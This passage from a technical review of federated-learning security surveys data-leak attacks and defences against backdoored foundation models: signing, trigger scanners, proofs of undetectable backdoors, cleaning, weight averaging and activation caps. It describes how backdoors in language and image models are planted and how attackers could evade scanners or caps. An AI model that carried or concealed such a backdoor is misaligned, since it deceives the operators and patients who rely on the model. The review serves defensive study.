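A larger batch makes each record safer but gives the attacker more records in total. Large batches also need more memory, and a client can't use a batch larger than its dataset, which for Clinic A is only 100 records. An attacker who needs only one record can make a unit harder to activate. Fowl and colleagues calculate that this can expose one record in every four batches on average, however large the batches are.

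Taking several local steps between rounds doesn't stop the leak either. When Fowl and colleagues split 64 images across eight local steps, about 70 per cent were still identifiable.

One-round fine-tuning gives a dishonest server fewer chances to extract data, and it would have protected most of the image that Sami and colleagues recovered through small adapters. But the LoRA attack needs only one round. Each client in one-round training also sends back a fully fine-tuned model, which is what Feng and Tramèr's attacker wants to read. The server would then have each client's captured records before averaging mixed them.

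### Differential privacy

Of these remedies, only differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn, whatever the starting weights. The usual method scales down each record's gradient if it exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise to the total. Apart from a small probability of failure, what an attacker observes can then change the odds that a record was in the data by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is called the privacy budget. That factor is about 2.7 for a budget of 1 and about 3,000 for a budget of 8.

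Operators have often accepted large privacy budgets because the guarantee seemed pessimistic. It assumes that one weight changes only if a particular record is present, and ordinary models rarely behave in nearly so extreme a way. Feng and Tramèr built models that do, and an attacker who could only query the finished model learned nearly as much as the guarantee allows. They conclude that budgets above 8, which at least one production federated system has used, are unsafe if the model's supplier is untrusted.

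Scaling and noise protect clients much less when used separately. Fowl and colleagues could still see private images after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The LoRA attack still worked with a standard deviation of 1, probably because the hostile model produces very large gradients. Clipping gradients to 1 stopped it, but may not stop an attacker who expects clipping. If a client shrinks its whole update by one factor, the ratio in the one-layer example stays the same.

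The amount of noise needed also depends on who is dishonest. An honest server can add the noise once to the combined update, which is enough against an outside supplier. If the server is dishonest, each client has to add enough noise to hide its own update. With 100 equal clients, the average update then contains ten times as much noise.

*TriShield* (2026) proposes a defence that clients can apply without the server's cooperation. Clients use a few hundred public texts to estimate which parts of an update the task needs, aiming to block leaks without reducing accuracy. Unlike differential privacy, this defence works only if the hostile part of the update can be separated from the useful part.

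Differential privacy can greatly reduce accuracy, but in the chest X-ray experiments described earlier, models pre-trained on other X-rays lost little. An operator who wants strong privacy without losing much accuracy therefore needs a foundation model pre-trained on closely matched data, and may have to get it from a small, specialised supplier that is harder to vet.

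## Checking and cleaning the starting weights

Vetting a supplier starts with checking that a downloaded model came from it, because anyone can upload a file under a familiar name. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the working group behind the main signing standard, says security researchers have published malicious versions of Meta's Llama models to show that a name doesn't prove where a model came from. He also describes interns who sabotaged one another's training runs by tampering with saved weights.

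### Signed weights

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released its model-signing tools in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A formal standard followed in June. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. For each file in the model, the supplier computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. The supplier then signs the list of hashes with a private key. The operator recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key.

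Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The model-sharing site Kaggle signs models as users upload them. But as of July 2026, OpenSSF described automatic signature checks in PyTorch and other common frameworks as a future step, so operators have to run the checks themselves.

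A valid signature shows that nobody altered the files between signing and checking. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that a signature doesn't guarantee that the model is robust. An insider could alter the weights before the supplier signs them, so CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. Suppliers can also sign statements about a model's training data or test scores. If a statement turns out to be false, the operator can tell who signed it and stop trusting them.

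A supplier can sign a model that it poisoned deliberately or unknowingly trained on a few hundred poisoned web pages, so the operator has to examine the weights as well as the signature.

### Scanning for triggers

From 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called TrojAI, in which teams competed to tell backdoored models from clean ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the operator has other models to compare them with, but the traces of a backdoor get lost in large networks. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

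Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion method for image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that would move pictures into each class. If a small sticker is enough to turn every lesion "benign", while every other diagnosis needs changes across half the picture, the model is suspect. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method can miss triggers spread across the whole image. The clinics would also have to fit their new final layer before scanning, because Neural Cleanse searches class by class and the downloaded model doesn't have their classes yet.

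A scanner can raise an alarm even when no one has attacked the model. Models can learn accidental shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, such as associating cows with grass. If most of the malignant lesions in the training photographs had a ruler beside them, a scanner might report the ruler as a trigger. The operator would still want to know about the shortcut, since anyone could exploit it.

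Searching a language model is harder because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by using the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Its scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different settings. It picks out strings that recur, then puts each one in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer, and the rest of the prompt attends to it unusually weakly. The scanner then tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

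The scanner needs the weights but no knowledge of the backdoor. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made the model produce a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The table compares the percentages of fixed-phrase backdoors that three scanners found in two model families.

| Scanner | What it assumes about the backdoor | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
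|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | a fixed trigger that the model has memorised | 100 | 83 |
| BAIT | a fixed output | 92 | 77 |
| ICLScan | an output the operator already knows | 33 | 42 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran all three scanners mostly on models they had poisoned themselves, and the two rival scanners did worse than their papers had reported. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 20.

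A clean scan is still useful because it lowers the estimated chance of a backdoor. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a fixed-phrase backdoor. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 such backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3 per cent. The calculation does not cover other kinds of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger.

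Scanning is easier when the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, part of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also activate it. For a model whose trigger was a deployment marker, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. Those phrases would have given a person reading the list a good clue, but an automatic test for changed behaviour would have passed the model.

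Detection also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* finds that it depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the model on poisoned data. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied backdoors added by fine-tuning, while *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined backdoors that entered during pre-training and made models switch language. These triggers used many of the same attention components that the models normally use to represent the output language, so a scanner that looks for a separate, abnormal mechanism might miss them.

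An operator can also monitor the finished model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers using a model's internal signals detected when a backdoor was about to activate, with an AUROC above 99 per cent in controlled tests. Such a monitor can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it can't establish that a model is clean before training begins.

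### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can find

Some backdoors may be impossible for any scanner to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this in two settings.

The first proof applies to any classifier, but only to detectors that query the model without seeing its weights. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, hidden in the input's small details. Without the attacker's secret key, nobody can feasibly forge this signature, so nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.

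The second covers detectors that have the weights and the training data, but applies only to two simple kinds of network: those built on random features and those with a single hidden layer. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used in it. Distinguishing the resulting network from a clean one would require solving problems that cryptographers and complexity theorists believe are intractable.

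The 2022 paper's conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions is broader than what it proves. The first proof doesn't apply to a server that downloads a ResNet, because the server has the weights, and the second doesn't cover ResNets. The proofs also show only that undetectable backdoors can exist. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results show that scanners can find many of the backdoors attackers have used in research.

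Later work has extended the result to more realistic models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression and whose other layers never stretch or shrink differences too much. Even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell a backdoored network from a clean one. This backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, whereas the usual kind lets a small trigger change the output. Choudhary and colleagues prove undetectability for standard pre-trained image classifiers, under a hardness assumption. Three existing scanners did little better than guessing on these classifiers.

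*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who act only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training on those examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. So a backdoor planted this way can't have the one-sided secrecy of a digital signature.

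This result has limited practical use because the operator would need correctly labelled examples with and without the trigger, which it normally doesn't have before an attack. If the backdoor was planted in pre-training, repeating the attacker's procedure could mean repeating the pre-training. The result also doesn't cover a supplier who edits the weights directly.

### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

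Since a clean scan is never conclusive, an operator could treat every downloaded model as poisoned and try to clean it before the first round. The simplest way is to fine-tune it on trusted data. Zhan and colleagues' experiments showed that this removes most of an ordinary backdoor but can leave much of a durable one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can make the signature-based backdoors they designed survive this kind of training completely. They left open whether this is also true of their backdoors that can't be detected from the weights.

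Pruning was usually the most effective of the seven defences that Li and colleagues tested, but on news articles with non-IID clients it lowered attack success only from 71.0 to 65.7 per cent. Pruning can't remove a backdoor without harming performance on ordinary inputs if the model uses the same units for both, and the study of language-switching triggers suggests that this is often the case.

More specialised training may work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal signals and trains it to behave well anyway. But Reese and colleagues concluded after several years of TrojAI that complete removal remains unsolved, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

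For some simple tasks, a guarantee is possible. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids giving the suspect model the input that an attacker has chosen. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but a backdoor makes the model output 0 when the input is 7. The operator picks a random number, say 5, and runs the model on 7 + 5 = 12 and on 5. Subtracting the outputs gives 36 − 15 = 21, the correct answer for 7, without running the model on 7. The real method chooses its random inputs so that each one looks ordinary.

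This works because the task has a known structure. The proofs cover linear rules, polynomials and certain functions of yes-or-no inputs. Diagnosing skin lesions from photographs has no such structure, because nobody could work out the diagnosis for a picture made by adding a random photograph to a picture of a lesion.

### Averaging with a second model

An operator could also average the suspect weights with those of a model from another source. Write the first model as $c_1 + d$, where $c_1$ is a clean model and $d$ is the change that created the backdoor. If the second model, $c_2$, is clean, the average is

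$$\frac{(c_1 + d) + c_2}{2} = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{2} + \frac{d}{2}$$

Averaging a backdoored model's weights with those of a second model halves $d$, the weight change that carries the backdoor, if the second model lacks that change. The attack success rate does not necessarily fall by half, because the backdoor may stop working or may still work with half the change. If the second model contains the same change, the average keeps all of $d$.

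Two models from different publishers can share a flaw. Both may be fine-tuned from one poisoned model, or both publishers may have trained on the same poisoned web pages. Models with completely separate histories are less likely to share a flaw, but averaging the weights of networks trained from different random starts does not work well. Averaging works best on closely related models, which are also the most likely to have inherited the same backdoor.

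Mixing the weights of two related models is most promising when the operator knows that the backdoor was introduced after the models diverged. Fine-mixing, a 2022 method that *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites, mixes a suspect fine-tuned language model with the original pre-trained weights, then fine-tunes the mixture on a little clean data. If the original weights are poisoned, the operator has no clean version to mix in.

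The server can still combine unrelated models by averaging their predictions. Suppose a sticker makes a poisoned model give a 99 per cent chance that a malignant lesion is benign, while clean models give 5 per cent. Averaging the poisoned model with one clean model gives 52 per cent, so the attack still succeeds, but adding a second clean model lowers the average to 36 per cent and the attack fails. The server could then train a new network to reproduce the averaged predictions and use that network as the starting point. This takes more work than downloading a model, and again fails if most of the models share the backdoor.

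### Capping activations during training

Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning Against Novel and Classic Backdoor Threats*, apply a defence in every round, based on the observation that triggers often produce abnormally large activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of a network to the next. Suppose a unit that raises the score for "benign" never exceeds 3 on ordinary photographs, but a blue sticker pushes it to 12. If the network halves this value before adding it to the score, the unit contributes 6 points, enough to outweigh 4 points of evidence for "malignant". Capping the unit at 3 reduces its contribution to 1.5 points and leaves ordinary photographs unaffected.

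The server sets the caps after combining the clients' models. If $g_c(x)$ is the model's score for class $c$ on image $x$, and $g_c(x;Z)$ is the score with caps $Z$, the server minimises

$$\sum_{x,c}\left[g_c(x;Z)-g_c(x)\right]^2+\lambda\sum_l\lVert z_l\rVert^2$$

where $z_l$ contains the caps for layer $l$. The first term keeps the scores close to what they were, and the second pushes the caps down. The server raises $\lambda$ as long as accuracy stays within a chosen limit, and lowers it otherwise. It uses synthetic images for this, so it needs no client data.

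Bi and Li tested the caps on a ResNet-18 against the poisoned synthetic data that Li and colleagues had studied. The table gives attack success rates for ten clients in per cent and, in brackets, the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset and client data | No defence | Pruning | Activation caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 92.7 | 84.8 (0.6) | 4.7 (3.1) |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 90.4 | 63.0 (0.7) | 19.2 (0.2) |
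| CIFAR-100, IID | 89.0 | 77.8 (1.2) | 8.3 (4.7) |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 81.6 | 64.9 (1.9) | 2.5 (4.6) |

With 100 clients, the caps left attack success at 9–20 per cent. They were less effective against backdoors planted by two malicious clients out of ten, reducing attack success from 60–97 per cent to 22–41 per cent. Without an attack, they lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.5 points.

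These are the best results of any defence tested against this attack, but they come from one type of network and from attackers who did not try to keep activations small. A supplier who knew about the caps could train a backdoor that works within the normal range of activations. Some of the synthetic images also contain the trigger, so the first term of the formula partly favours preserving the backdoor. The caps evidently worked anyway, but they might not with more poisoned images.

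The caps also leave the weights unchanged, so the backdoor may still be in the weights that every clinic holds. The server doesn't send the caps to the clients, so that malicious clients can't adapt to them. An operator would therefore have to supply the caps with the finished model, and a clinic that ran the weights without them could lose the protection.

### When the foundation model stays in use

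With plain weight initialisation, the server uses $w_{pre}$ once. If someone discovers a backdoor in round 100, the operator can repair the shared model, and nothing in later rounds will put the backdoor back. With an anchor, the server blends $w_{pre}$ in again after the repair, which can restore the backdoor.

The toy model of an inherited backdoor shows how quickly a repair could be undone. Suppose a perfect repair removes the whole backdoor after round 100, honest training erodes 2 per cent of any remaining backdoor each round, and the server keeps blending in the poisoned $w_{pre}$. With a constant anchor of 0.1, 57 per cent of the backdoor has returned after ten rounds and 75 per cent after 20. With FedBaF's fading anchor, about 29 per cent has returned by round 200. Without the repair, 32 per cent would remain at that point, so the repair has made little difference by then.

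FedBaF might restore it faster than that. Its anchor gets stronger when the clients change the model more, and they may well make larger changes after a repair that damaged useful weights.

An operator who uses an anchor should therefore clean $w_{pre}$ itself and blend in only the cleaned copy. Operators who can't do that should set the anchor strength to zero before repairing the shared model. Cleaning also changes the hashes, so the supplier's signature no longer matches. Under CoSAI's approach, whoever made the change adds a new signature, which keeps a record of both versions.

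The server also needs to repeat its checks. CoSAI recommends verifying a model's signature as close as possible to each use, which for an anchor means every round, because someone could replace the stored file after the first check. If better scanners appear or someone publishes a new trigger during training, the operator should rescan both $w_{pre}$ and the shared model. The server has to fit activation caps after it blends $w_{pre}$ into the clients' average, because clients receive the blended model.

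In FedBaF, the clinics don't have the foundation model file, so they can't check it against the supplier's signature. They can scan each shared model, but a clean result applies only to that round's weights, and the server blends in more of the foundation model before the next round.
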